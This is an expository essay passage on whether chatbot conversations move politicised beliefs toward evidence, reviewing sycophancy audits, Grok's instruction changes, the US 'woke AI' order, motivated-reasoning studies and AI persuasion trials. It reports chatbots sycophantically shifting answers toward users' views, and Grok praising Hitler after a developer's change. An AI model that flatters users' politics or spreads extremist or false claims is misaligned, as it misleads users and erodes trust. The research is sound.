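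Chatbots also follow the user more closely as a conversation gets longer, although the evidence is patchy. Timoneda scored the replies that the systems gave on abortion while the user was still describing her views. DeepSeek's replies followed the user three times as closely by the last of these statements as at the first, so it had often conveyed a position before it refused to state one. In Bisbee and colleagues' audit, the chatbots' wording grew only slightly more like the user's as the conversation went on. Another study that Timoneda cites found that sustained argument over several turns produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question.

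Timoneda's climate sceptics gave their opinions and demanded a straight answer, but they did not argue in that sense. Grok moved closer to the consensus in response, by almost a point each time. A user who brings a list of objections and answers every reply might have more success in moving a chatbot away from the consensus. Nobody has yet shown that the four firm systems would give the same answers after an hour of such argument.

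Finally, the audits tested different products. Bisbee and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model with a reputation for flattery. OpenAI withdrew one GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the updated model agreed with users too readily. GPT-5.5 is much newer, so some of the disagreement between the audits may reflect improvements in the models. On the causes of warming and the safety of vaccines, most current systems would give the sisters the same finding, though they may well add different remarks.

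### What happened when the owner stepped in

Grok is the best-documented case of a developer changing a chatbot's answers. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and started publishing them.

Two months later, Musk promised to fix Grok's answer about Western civilisation. *The New York Times* put a set of political questions to Grok's May and July versions, and Brookings reports that more than half of the answers had moved to the right. In July, xAI also told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X and calling itself "MechaHitler". *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on how Americans see bias in AI, attributes the episode to hasty changes that Musk pushed through. xAI removed the line about political incorrectness,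 but in its apology it put most of the blame on other instructions, which had told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was replying to and not to worry about giving offence.

These side effects arise because an instruction written to fix one irritating answer applies to every conversation, including those with extremists whose tone the chatbot is now instructed to match. Fine-tuning is not much more precise. Brookings gave seven chatbots two political quizzes in autumn 2025. Grok had moved clearly to the right on one but still came out as an "establishment liberal" on the other. Gab's chatbot, Arya, came out as thoroughly conservative, but when Brookings repeated its questions, Arya changed its answer to 42.5% of them. Truth Social's chatbot cited conservative outlets but still scored as left-wing.

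The philosopher Dan Williams, whose argument Hvylya summarises, thinks Grok illustrates how hard it is to make a language model follow an ideology, since its verdicts roughly match those of professional fact-checkers when it can search the web. He has a point, because a model trained on an enormous amount of text, most of which treats vaccines as safe, won't easily come to deny this in every answer. But Timoneda's results suggest that an owner can still promote an ideology quite effectively without that, if the chatbot tells sceptics something different from what it tells everyone else.

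Changes of this sort can also escape notice. Timoneda had saved conversations about abortion from February 2026 with an older version, Grok 3. Its answers shifted towards the views of users on both sides, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. By July, Grok 4.3 averaged 4.4 for strong liberals, while its answers to strong conservatives still matched their views. Yet the overall average fell only from 5.1 to 4.7, counting refusals as 5. Timoneda can't say whether xAI intended any of this, and nobody can repeat the February test because Grok 3 is no longer available.

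### The US order on "woke AI"

Governments can apply pressure too. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that restricts which language models federal agencies may buy. Models must be "truth-seeking", meaning that they answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. They must also show "ideological neutrality", which bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

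In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by March 2026. Agencies are to ask vendors for documents such as a summary of how they trained and tested the model, and for a way for users to report bad answers. The guidance doesn't apply to what companies sell to the public, but a developer that wants government contracts may prefer to adjust one model rather than maintain two.

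The case for the order starts with a perceived left-leaning bias in chatbots. When Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors showed Americans how popular models discuss contentious topics, both Republicans and Democrats saw this bias, Harrison (2025) reports. The researchers could also prompt many of the models to be more neutral, which more users trusted, so the order does not require the impossible. Developers have also sometimes distorted facts in pursuit of a social aim. Google's Gemini, for example, once produced historically inaccurate pictures of Nazis and of America's founders, possibly because Google had overcorrected for racial bias. Conservatives also object to the sources that chatbots choose. Fox News complained that ChatGPT, when asked about a Democratic candidate, said that Republicans had attacked him over old Reddit posts but not what he had written, and cited a paywalled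 article. This was a single query, but a taxpayer might reasonably want the government to check for such things before buying a chatbot.

The truth-seeking requirement is hard to fault as written, and a chatbot that met it would satisfy much of premise 3. Critics mostly object to the other principle. According to Brookings, the order defines ideological bias so broadly that it includes unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Some of the questions behind these terms are empirical, such as whether lenders treat otherwise similar applicants differently by race, even if people also use the terms as slogans. Classing the whole subject as ideology means taking a side on those questions before looking at the evidence. The order also isn't even-handed, because it names the errors of only one political side.

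The evidence of slant also doesn't fully support the case for the order. Hall's study measured perceived slant, and readers can perceive a slant in an accurate answer if the facts favour one party's position. To remove that slant, a vendor would have to make the answer less accurate.

Brookings fears that companies will shift their chatbots to the right to please officials. It found no sign of this among the mainstream chatbots in autumn 2025, except in Grok. But the budget office had not yet issued its guidance, and the threat of losing a contract could influence companies for years without anyone noticing. It also matters who decides what is true, because an official who checked a chatbot's answer about vaccines and autism against the CDC's website would now mark a good answer wrong.

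An agency could ask developers for results that it can read without judging the facts about a topic such as vaccines. Timoneda suggests publishing four for each topic: how many users get an answer, how much their politics affect whether they get one, how much their politics affect the position the answer takes, and what a refusal conveys. These results would have revealed the changes to Grok that didn't show up in the averages, but they wouldn't reveal that a chatbot was telling everyone the same falsehood. Someone would still have to compare its answers with the evidence, preferably someone who doesn't work for the government that is buying it.

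## Why better-informed people can be further apart

Suppose a chatbot gives both sisters the same accurate answer about vaccine deaths. According to Premise 4, people with political stakes revise their beliefs in response. Whether they do probably depends on why they were wrong. They may lack information, be protecting their place among friends and allies, or trust different sources. Each explanation implies a different result from talking to a chatbot.

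### Nobody has answered her question

The simplest explanation is that people disagree with scientists because they don't know what scientists know. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) calls this the science comprehension thesis. The thesis also covers people who know the facts but judge them hastily, and so worry more about a terrorist attack, which is easy to picture, than about gradual climate change.

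If this explanation is right, a chatbot has a big advantage over a leaflet. A leaflet covers the questions most readers are likely to have, but the elder sister's doubt may be about a neighbour who died of a heart attack two weeks after his second dose. A chatbot can tell her roughly how many men of his age die of heart attacks in any fortnight, and how researchers check whether vaccination raises the number. If she was wrong only because nobody had explained this, explaining it to her should change her mind, whatever her politics.

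### Science literacy and climate change

The thesis also implies that people who know more science should agree more. Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues tested this on 1,540 American adults. Participants rated the risk climate change poses on a scale of 0 to 10, took a science quiz (one question was whether antibiotics kill viruses), attempted 14 mathematical word problems and answered questions about their values. The researchers compared "hierarchical individualists", who accept social rank and want society to leave individuals alone, with "egalitarian communitarians", who want less inequality and more collective provision. On average, the first group leans slightly right and the second slightly left.

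Overall, concern about the climate fell very slightly as test scores rose. Among egalitarians, concern rose slightly with scores (a correlation of +0.08), while among individualists it fell slightly (−0.12). The gap between the groups was therefore widest among the people who knew the most science. The groups' views on nuclear power also moved further apart as scores rose. A later study, *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy*, found a similar pattern in views on immigration.

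These correlations are tiny. Test scores accounted for less than 2% of the variation in concern within either group, while the groups' average ratings were more than four points apart (7.4 and 3.15). The results are better evidence that general scientific knowledge doesn't close the gap than that it widens the gap.

The quiz also didn't cover climate science. Someone can know that antibiotics don't kill viruses and still believe that the sun is causing global warming, for a reason nobody has discussed with him. So the study is evidence that better schooling wouldn't end the disagreement, but we can't tell from it whether answering a person's own doubt would help.

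### Protecting one's place in the group

Kahan and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that people judge evidence in a way that protects their standing in a group. Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition. They imagine a man who works at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City. His opinion about the climate has no noticeable effect on it, since he is one consumer and one voter among millions. But if he tells his coworkers that he is worried about climate change, they may shun him. An English professor in Boston would have similar trouble if she called climate change a hoax.

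Both of them have a good personal reason to believe what their friends believe. They needn't be aware of that reason, because people unconsciously seek out and credit evidence that suits their group. When everyone does this, the public fails to agree on facts it needs. Kahan and colleagues compare the result to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by grazing one more cow, but together they ruin the pasture.

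Knowledge doesn't solve this problem and might make it worse, because someone who is good with evidence is also good at finding reasons to dismiss it. Kahan and colleagues offered this as their best provisional reading of the survey and called for experiments to test it.

### The gun-ban experiment

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, reported such an experiment. They showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study and asked what the results showed. For some participants the study tested a skin cream. For others it compared cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* illustrates the task with these figures:

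| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share of cities where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The last column, which participants had to work out, shows that cities with a ban did better. But most people who try such problems compare 223 with 75, or with 107, and conclude that the ban increased crime. Some participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so the correct answer was that cities with a ban did worse.

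Most participants (59%) got the task wrong. When the task was about a skin cream, people who scored higher on a numeracy test did better, and politics made no difference. When it was about a gun ban, people did better if the correct answer suited their politics. In the researchers' statistical model, this advantage was 25 percentage points for people with low numeracy and 45 points for people with high numeracy.

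Their explanation is that a liberal who glances at the table sees what looks like proof that gun bans increase crime. She dislikes this, so she keeps working until she finds the mistake. A conservative who is just as good at arithmetic likes the first impression and stops there. This selective use of ability with numbers is known as motivated numeracy. The evidence that ability makes the bias worse is the 20-point difference between the two advantages, which had a margin of error of ±16 points.

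Kahan and colleagues don't think better-informed people are further apart on most subjects. Americans aren't polarised over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example, and on questions like that the researchers expect people who understand science better to be right more often.

### Attempts to repeat it

Most other researchers have failed to reproduce the full result. The original researchers blamed earlier failures on small samples of untypical people, and Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), asked in a blog post whether one of the failures was a convincing replication.

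Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tried to meet this objection. They used a nationally representative panel of 2,355 Americans, which one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable, and kept the original numbers in the table. Each participant saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, but being good with numbers helped them just as much when it didn't. On gun control, the bias was 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half. This is the reverse of the original finding, though it could be chance.

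Stagnaro and colleagues also count one independent team, in Australia, that reproduced the original result, six that failed to and three that got mixed results. The count depends partly on how the effect is defined. For example, they list as a failure *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019), which tested 746 western Europeans on immigration. Connor and colleagues say that they did reproduce motivated numeracy, but that the most numerate people were no more polarised than the rest.

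Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, found no political bias. In October 2020 they showed 1,500 Americans similar tables about masks, lockdowns, the drug hydroxychloroquine and a possible vaccine. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well whichever result the table showed. People's expectations mattered more than their politics. When asked whether a table showed that a dry cough is more common with COVID-19 than with flu, 86% answered that it is, although half the tables were meant to show the opposite.

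The researchers recruited participants through an online service, so the objection that such samples are untypical still applies. It was also hard to know in October 2020 which answers would protect Democrats' identity and which would protect Republicans'. The researchers expected Democrats to be more likely than Republicans to see harm in a COVID-19 vaccine, partly because Kamala Harris had expressed doubts about one released by the Trump administration.

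The idea that people who are good with numbers are the most biased now looks doubtful. The evidence that politics affects how people read data is stronger, since the effect in Stagnaro and colleagues' study was still about 8 points after they adjusted for what participants already believed about the question.

### When people trust different sources

People often have reason to doubt the results they don't want to hear. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue that this undermines many experiments on motivated reasoning. When researchers change a study's result from one a conservative would like to one she would dislike, they usually also make it fit less well with what she has heard before. When they attribute a statement to a Democrat instead of a Republican, they also change how reliable she thinks the speaker is.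 Someone who cared only about the truth would respond to these changes too.

The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath made a similar argument about climate change in 2019. They reviewed the evidence for motivated reasoning and concluded that it fits equally well with a public that wants to be accurate but disagrees about which evidence is credible.

A small calculation shows how far apart this can leave people. Suppose Anna and Beth each give a claim a probability of 0.3, and a chatbot says that it is true. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply her odds by

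P(chatbot says "true" | claim is true) / P(chatbot says "true" | claim is false).

Anna thinks the chatbot is right 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. Her ratio is 0.90/0.10, or 9, so her odds go from 3:7 to 27:7 and her probability rises to 0.79. Beth thinks the chatbot would say "true" with probability 0.95 if the claim were true and 0.90 if it were false, because its makers want people to believe the claim. Her ratio is about 1.06, and her probability rises only to 0.31.

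Beth's reasoning is reasonable given what she thinks of the chatbot. She learned almost nothing from the answer because she expected it. If the chatbot had called the claim false, her probability would have dropped to 0.18. If she had instead heard "true" from five such chatbots, her probability would have risen only to 0.36, even if she thought they were independent. It might change more if the chatbot showed her something she could check without relying on its word, such as a calculation or a document from a source she trusts.

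Differing trust can also explain why better-informed people might be further apart, even when they aren't protecting their standing with anyone. Suppose two people both give a claim a 0.5 probability of being true, then follow different experts, who disagree about it. Each thinks her own experts are right 60% of the time. After one report each, their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. After five, they are 0.88 and 0.12, if both people treat the reports as independent.

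Maguire and colleagues quote a good reply from Kahan, that a person's wish to stay in line with her group may cause both her prior beliefs and how she judges new evidence. Adjusting for prior beliefs could then hide the motive without ruling it out. Adjusting for trust could do the same. Beth, for example, may distrust the chatbot because its answers would get her into arguments with her friends.

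The table experiments also give Kahan some support. Participants only had to say what the numbers showed, which they could do even if they distrusted the study. A hurried reader might answer with what she expected to see, but trust can't easily explain all of the remaining 8-point effect.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations could all be partly right, and the same person might need information on one question and be protecting her identity on another. But they lead to different predictions about what happens when someone discusses a politicised claim with an accurate chatbot.

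| | Lack of information | Identity-protective cognition | Differing trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should move? | Anyone whose own doubt the chatbot answers, whatever her politics | Mainly people whose friends don't mind what they believe about the claim | People who think the chatbot would have answered differently if the claim were false |
| How far? | A long way, if the doubt was her main reason | Hardly at all, or even away from the evidence | Anything from Beth's 0.01 to Anna's 0.49 |
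| For how long? | Until she forgets the explanation or hears a new objection | Until she is back among people who disagree | Until someone she trusts more contradicts the chatbot |
| Should hiding the source matter? | No, because the explanation persuades her | Only a little, because the conclusion is the threat | Yes, and people who distrust chatbots should move more when they don't know that one wrote the answer |

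The predictions for identity-protective cognition are the least certain, because people usually talk to chatbots in private. The refinery worker can concede a point to ChatGPT without his coworkers knowing. If he mainly fears their reaction, privacy should help him, at least until the subject comes up at work. It may not help at all if he has absorbed the group's view so thoroughly that he defends it even when alone. Dialogue trials, which randomly assign people to discuss a belief with a chatbot and measure the belief before and after, can test many of the predictions in the table. But if they measure beliefs only while people are alone at a computer, they can't show what happens to those beliefs when people next see their friends.

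Kahan said in *Yale study concludes public apathy over climate change unrelated to science literacy*, a 2012 Yale news release, that more information could help even people with something at stake, if accepting it did not feel "akin to betrayal". He and his colleagues suggested using speakers from different cultural groups and presenting policies in ways that appeal to different values. A chatbot could follow the second suggestion by discussing nuclear power with someone who likes the idea of a technical solution to climate change, as long as it still told them that humans are causing the warming.

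A chatbot can also help people defend what they already believe. In a March 2026 Verasight survey of 1,000 American adults, 7.9% said they had used chatbots to gather information to win an argument. People who aren't good enough with numbers to find a flaw in an unwelcome study can now ask a chatbot to look for one.

### Whether trust in chatbots divides by party

If trust matters as much as Druckman and McGrath suggest, a source that both parties trust equally could narrow the gap between them in a way that newspapers can't. Writing in *Eos*, Sanders and Hendricks hoped that people who thought climate scientists were biased would find chatbots more objective.

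So far, Democrats and Republicans trust chatbots about equally, but neither group trusts them much. *Where Americans get and trust political information* (Shin, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,954 Americans. Only 12% trusted chatbots for political information most of the time or just about always, and more than half almost never did. About one in ten people in each party trusted them, whereas more than half of Democrats and about a quarter of Republicans trusted traditional media. Trust in chatbots varied more by age than by party, with 17% of adults under 30 trusting them and 6% of those aged 65 or over.

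Polls from 2026 show small gaps between the parties in attitudes to AI, with Republicans slightly more favourable. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), a June survey of 2,585 people by a US news service, found that 39% of Republicans, 34% of Democrats and 28% of independents trusted AI for information on politics and current events. The Center Square says they trust it "a great deal", but the figures probably include people with milder trust. In Verasight's survey, 59% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats were uncomfortable using a chatbot to help them decide how to vote.

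Republicans and Democrats are moving apart faster in their views of the companies that make AI. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score in the Axios Harris Poll was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in May 2026. The partisan gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. People can dislike a company and still believe its chatbot, but if this trend continues, some Democrats may begin to treat ChatGPT's answers as Beth would.

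Beth's case depends on whether people think the chatbot would have answered differently if the claim were false, and none of these pollsters asked about that. People's answers may vary with the subject. A Republican might rely on ChatGPT for the date of an election but assume that somebody in California had decided its answer on climate change before he asked. His ratio could be close to 9 for the date and close to 1 for the climate, and a pollster would still count him as someone who trusts chatbots.

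## Whether conversations with chatbots move beliefs towards the evidence

Since 2024, researchers have run enough dialogue trials to fairly test premise 4, that people with political stakes revise their beliefs in response. The results also help show whether missing information, group loyalty or distrust best explains why people reject the evidence.

### One conversation, step by step

Most of these trials copy the design of *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. Psychologists had often explained belief in conspiracy theories as a way to meet a need, such as feeling in control or special, which would make evidence against the theories useless. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were generic. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, and their reasons for believing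 it differ. The researchers recruited 2,190 American believers for two experiments with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time.

Suppose one of them, Carl, thinks that NASA faked the moon landings. He describes the theory in his own words and gives his evidence, that the flag in the photographs seems to wave although the moon has no wind. The model condenses this into a single statement, and Carl rates his confidence in it at 80 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The software then randomly assigns him to discuss either his theory or a neutral topic. If he is assigned his theory, the software gives the model his reasons and rating and instructs it to "very effectively persuade" him to give the theory up. Carl knows he is talking to an AI.

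The model starts with the flag. It might explain that a rod along the top edge held the flag out, and add that thousands of people would have had to keep the secret for over 50 years. (Both points come from real conversations in a later study, Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Just the Facts* (2026).) Carl might reply that the photographs show no stars, and the model would answer that too. After three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average, he rates the same statement again, this time at 64.

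Carl's 16-point drop is not yet a measure of the effect, since some people's ratings would drift down anyway. The researchers therefore fitted an equation to everyone's ratings:

rating after = a + b × (1 if the person discussed the theory, 0 if not) + c × rating before.

The effect was a decrease of 16.8 points in the first experiment (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7) and 12.3 points in the second (10.1 to 14.7).

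News reports usually give the result as a 20% reduction, meaning that believers' average confidence fell by about a fifth, compared with 1–3% in the comparison groups. This figure is easily mistaken for the share of believers who gave up their theory. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of those who did not. Most of the others who discussed their theory still believed it, many of them less firmly.

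People were more surprised by how long the effect lasted than by how large it was. Costello and colleagues recontacted participants from the first experiment after ten days and two months, and found that the effect had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation. About 14% did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original beliefs, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

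The conversations also reduced belief in political conspiracy theories. Belief that fraud decided the 2020 US election fell by about 11 points more than in the comparison group, and belief in COVID-19 conspiracies by about 12. Among people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview, the effect was only about 6 points, with a range of uncertainty that nearly included zero. In a later trial by members of the same group, short conversations with AI also reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories (*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*).

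This finding is striking, but it only partly tests premise 4, because participants chose their own theories. Carl, for example, can probably give his up without losing a friend or changing his vote.

### Climate change

Climate change is a harder case. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked people for their main reservation about climate change, then randomly divided the 1,947 who gave one into three groups. One group discussed the reservation with ChatGPT, another discussed something unrelated, and the third read a text about the scientific consensus.

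The conversations substantially reduced people's conviction in their reservations, while the text made no significant difference. Those who had talked about climate change also became more willing to make sacrifices and gave more to a climate charity. Republicans moved less than Democrats and independents, but still substantially. After a month, 35–40% of the effect remained.

But many of these reservations were not errors. The most common, that climate change has natural causes (15%), is false, but the next two were feeling overwhelmed by the problem (10%) and concern about what climate policies would do to the economy (8%). Someone who feels overwhelmed isn't mistaken, and the economic costs are a fair subject for debate. So the main result mixes correction with reassurance. The most relevant people for premise 4 are the roughly 290, spread over three groups, who attributed climate change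 to natural causes.

*The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism*, by Hornsey, Bretter and colleagues, later published in *Nature Climate Change*, reported less encouraging results. In the first experiment, 949 climate sceptics had short conversations with ChatGPT. They became slightly less confident in their initial view and slightly more willing to act. In the second, with 333 people, general scepticism also fell a little and support for climate policies rose. The effects on scepticism varied between the experiments and did not last. Doubling the conversation from three rounds to six made no difference.

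The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Hornsey and colleagues studied sceptics, while Czarnek and colleagues studied anyone with a reservation, including people who accepted the science but felt helpless. The papers also emphasised different outcomes. Czarnek and colleagues found a large effect on people's particular reservations, but they too found only a small effect on general beliefs and attitudes about the climate. Someone who learns that the sun's output hasn't risen may drop that argument but keep their conclusion because they have other arguments for it.

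The comparison groups also differed, as Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*. Czarnek and colleagues compared the climate conversation with an unrelated one, while Hornsey and colleagues compared theirs with reading a press release about a climate report. The press release may also have changed people's views, which would make the conversation look less effective. This probably explains little of the difference in results, though, since the consensus text in Czarnek and colleagues' trial did not reduce people's reservations.

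The difference in durability may be partly a matter of sample size. According to Remshard and colleagues, Hornsey and colleagues' effect had gone completely after two weeks. But small samples can't distinguish "gone" from "mostly gone". If 333 people split evenly into two groups, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about

1.96 × √(1/166 + 1/167) ≈ 0.21 standard deviations.

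Using people's earlier ratings would narrow this, and losing participants before the follow-up would widen it. If the conversation had an initial effect of 0.3 standard deviations and 36% of it remained at the follow-up, that remaining effect of 0.11 would usually be too small to detect.

It's still odd that the climate effects faded when the conspiracy effects did not. This is possibly because someone who doubts the moon landings will hear little more about them, whereas a climate sceptic may hear the case against climate science again on the radio the next morning. This explanation fits the election-fraud theory less well, since its believers also hear it repeated. It remains a guess, because nobody recorded what participants read or heard between the conversation and the follow-up.

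### Ratings and behaviour

Almost every result so far is a number that a participant chose on a slider. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, object that most researchers in this field equate persuasion with a short-term change in such numbers. The word ordinarily also covers what people do and where they look for information afterwards.

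People might also lower their ratings because they can guess what the researchers want, which is easy when they rate a belief, argue about it for eight minutes and then rate it again. The teams that run these trials reply that earlier research found little of this behaviour in anonymous online studies, and that hardly anyone would remember two months later what the researchers wanted. The second reply is stronger, but it only applies to effects that last that long.

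Czarnek and colleagues' charity donations are some evidence of behaviour, and a trial in China supplies more. The researchers, who published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, offered a vaccine chatbot to the parents of girls aged 12 to 15. They randomised whole school classes, a method called cluster randomisation, because parents who know each other might otherwise share the chatbot with the comparison group. About 2,700 parents took part. Within two weeks, about 7% of those offered the chatbot had booked or obtained an HPV vaccination for their daughter, compared with about 2% of the rest. (HPV is a virus that can cause cervical cancer.)

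These parents spent time and money, so politeness towards the researchers can't easily explain the result. But the comparison group received no extra help, and a good leaflet or a call from a nurse might have had some of the same effect. The HPV vaccine also doesn't divide Chinese parents by political party. Some of them probably just hadn't got round to the vaccination, which is a much easier problem than the elder sister's.

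### What does the work

A conversation with a chatbot could change someone's mind because of the evidence, because the chatbot seems neutral or expert, or because it is pleasant to talk to. *Just the Facts* tested these possibilities by removing one feature of the conversation at a time. The first experiment used GPT-4 with 1,290 participants, and the second used GPT-5.2 with 903. All the participants were Americans who believed a conspiracy theory.

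| Experiment | Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Standard | 10.9 |
| First | Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| First | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| First | Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | Model told to persuade without evidence or argument | 3.8 |
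| Second | Standard | 14.6 |
| Second | One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Second | Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Only the version without evidence was clearly weaker than the standard one. In that version the model still wrote that the theory was false, but relied on analogies and appeals to sympathy, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. Its conversations averaged fewer than one specific factual claim, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The first experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 6 or 7 points, so the other differences it found are too small to interpret.

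A single message written for the person had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation (margin of error 58% to 101%). This is surprising, and it counts slightly against the idea that conversation is what helps. If it is right, the younger sister's four paragraphs might have done nearly as much good as a long talk with a chatbot, provided that they answered her sister's actual reasons. She would have had to ask her sister for those reasons before consulting the chatbot.

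The chatbot's manner seems to matter less than the evidence it gives. Wardle and colleagues noticed in the transcripts of the original trial that the model often used techniques from motivational interviewing without being told to. In this style of counselling, the counsellor asks open questions, and affirms and summarises what the client says. *Just the Facts* found, however, that people who received more of this rapport-building did not change their minds more, while those who received more evidence and more references to sources did. This is only a correlation, but it fits the experimental results.

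*Just the Facts* cites a trial by Boissin and colleagues (2025) in which participants talked to an AI, but some believed it was a human expert. Belief fell by about the same amount in both groups. Humans with the same evidence might therefore do as well, although few people could produce it for whichever theory a stranger named.

A serious objection to applying these results to ordinary chatbots is that the researchers gave the model its conclusion in advance. Wardle and colleagues reprint the instruction from the original trial, which includes the theory, the user's rating and the goal of persuading the user that the theory is unsupported. A model told to inform rather than persuade worked just as well, so the goal of persuading isn't essential, but that model was also told to provide counterarguments. The elder sister's own chatbot has no such instructions, and in Timoneda's audits Grok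 made concessions to many vaccine sceptics. The trials show what happens when a chatbot gives people good evidence, but they can't show that a chatbot will do so when nobody has told it which side is wrong.

### Thinking it over without a chatbot

Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, tested a chatbot that offered no facts. Street epistemology is the practice of asking people how they arrived at their beliefs. The researchers chose people who believed a conspiracy theory but had some doubt, rating it 6 to 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. The chatbot asked some of them for their reasons and then for their reservations. Others reflected on their reasons or their reservations without a chatbot.

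Belief weakened in every group in Meyer and colleagues' study, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Some of the decline may be ordinary drift, because the study mainly compared people's ratings with their own earlier ones. The chatbots in the other trials seem to have done more than make people stop and think. In *Just the Facts*, all participants wrote out their reasons before the conversation, and those who then talked about something else moved by only 1.4 points. In one version, which recorded belief before participants elaborated on their reasons, belief started about as high and fell about as far as in the other versions.

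Their most useful result is that people also became less confident in beliefs that weren't conspiracy theories, such as "Spicy food is not only flavorful but also beneficial for metabolism", after reflecting on their reservations about them. This kind of reflection lowers confidence in whatever a person reflects on. That helps someone who is too sure of a falsehood, but a chatbot that lowered a parent's confidence that vaccines don't cause autism would leave her worse off. A chatbot that presents evidence has at least some chance of weakening false beliefs without weakening true ones, although it can also argue for a falsehood, and whether it would succeed as often is a separate question.

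The most conspiracy-minded participants in Meyer and colleagues' study didn't change their beliefs at all. In the original trial, where the chatbot supplied evidence, the beliefs of the top tenth on a similar measure still moved by 9 points. The two studies used different measures and samples, so the contrast is only suggestive. Convinced believers may have already reflected on their beliefs, and may need to hear something new.

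### When there is little evidence yet

If chatbots change beliefs mainly by presenting evidence, they should do worse when less evidence is available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this after two shootings in the United States. The first experiment ran 3 to 11 days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump in July 2024, and the second ran 6 to 8 days after another gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analysis included 472 people from the first experiment and 1,042 from the second, all of whom suspected a conspiracy. Some discussed their suspicion with a version of Google's Gemini, some read a list of 15 facts about the shooting, and some debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions.

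In both experiments, belief fell by about 7 points more among those who discussed the shooting than among those who debated pets, roughly half the effect in the original trial. It also fell by about 6 points more with the conversation than with the list of facts, so the list had very little effect. Republicans were more inclined to suspect a conspiracy, but the researchers found no reliable difference between the parties in how much belief fell.

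Gemini had few facts to offer about Trump's attacker, who left no manifesto. It wrote more about what was still unknown and about relying on credible sources. The conversations didn't increase trust in the official explanation, perhaps because officials had explained so little. More facts were available about Kirk's death, but in 34 conversations Gemini denied that he had been murdered, presumably because it was relying on training text from before the event. Seven of these conversations were with people in the analysis. Excluding them reduces the sample to 1,035 and barely changes the results.

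The lasting benefits were inconsistent. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, people who had discussed it with Gemini were less likely to suspect a hidden truth behind the second. Participants in the Kirk experiment showed no such difference when asked about a later attack on a church.

A fall in belief shows progress only if the belief was too strong to begin with. Researchers can assume this about the belief that the moon landings were faked, but not about beliefs concerning last week's news, and politicised scientific questions are often just as unsettled at first. Suppose that in February 2020 someone had instructed a chatbot to talk people out of suspecting a laboratory accident in Wuhan. It would probably have reduced their belief by a few points, and researchers running a trial would have counted this as a success. But the origin of the virus was an open question then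 and still is. Someone who was 90% sure of an accident should have become less sure, while someone who was 30% sure had no obvious reason to move.

### Who would choose such a conversation

The participants in most of these trials were paid volunteers. According to *Just the Facts*, they signed up without knowing that the study concerned conspiracy theories, so they didn't join because they wanted to argue. The samples may still exclude the most committed believers, and being paid gives participants a reason to stay to the end. Even so, 32 people in the Trump experiment abandoned the conversation about the shooting, compared with 3 who abandoned the one about pets. The researchers rightly counted these people as not having changed their minds.

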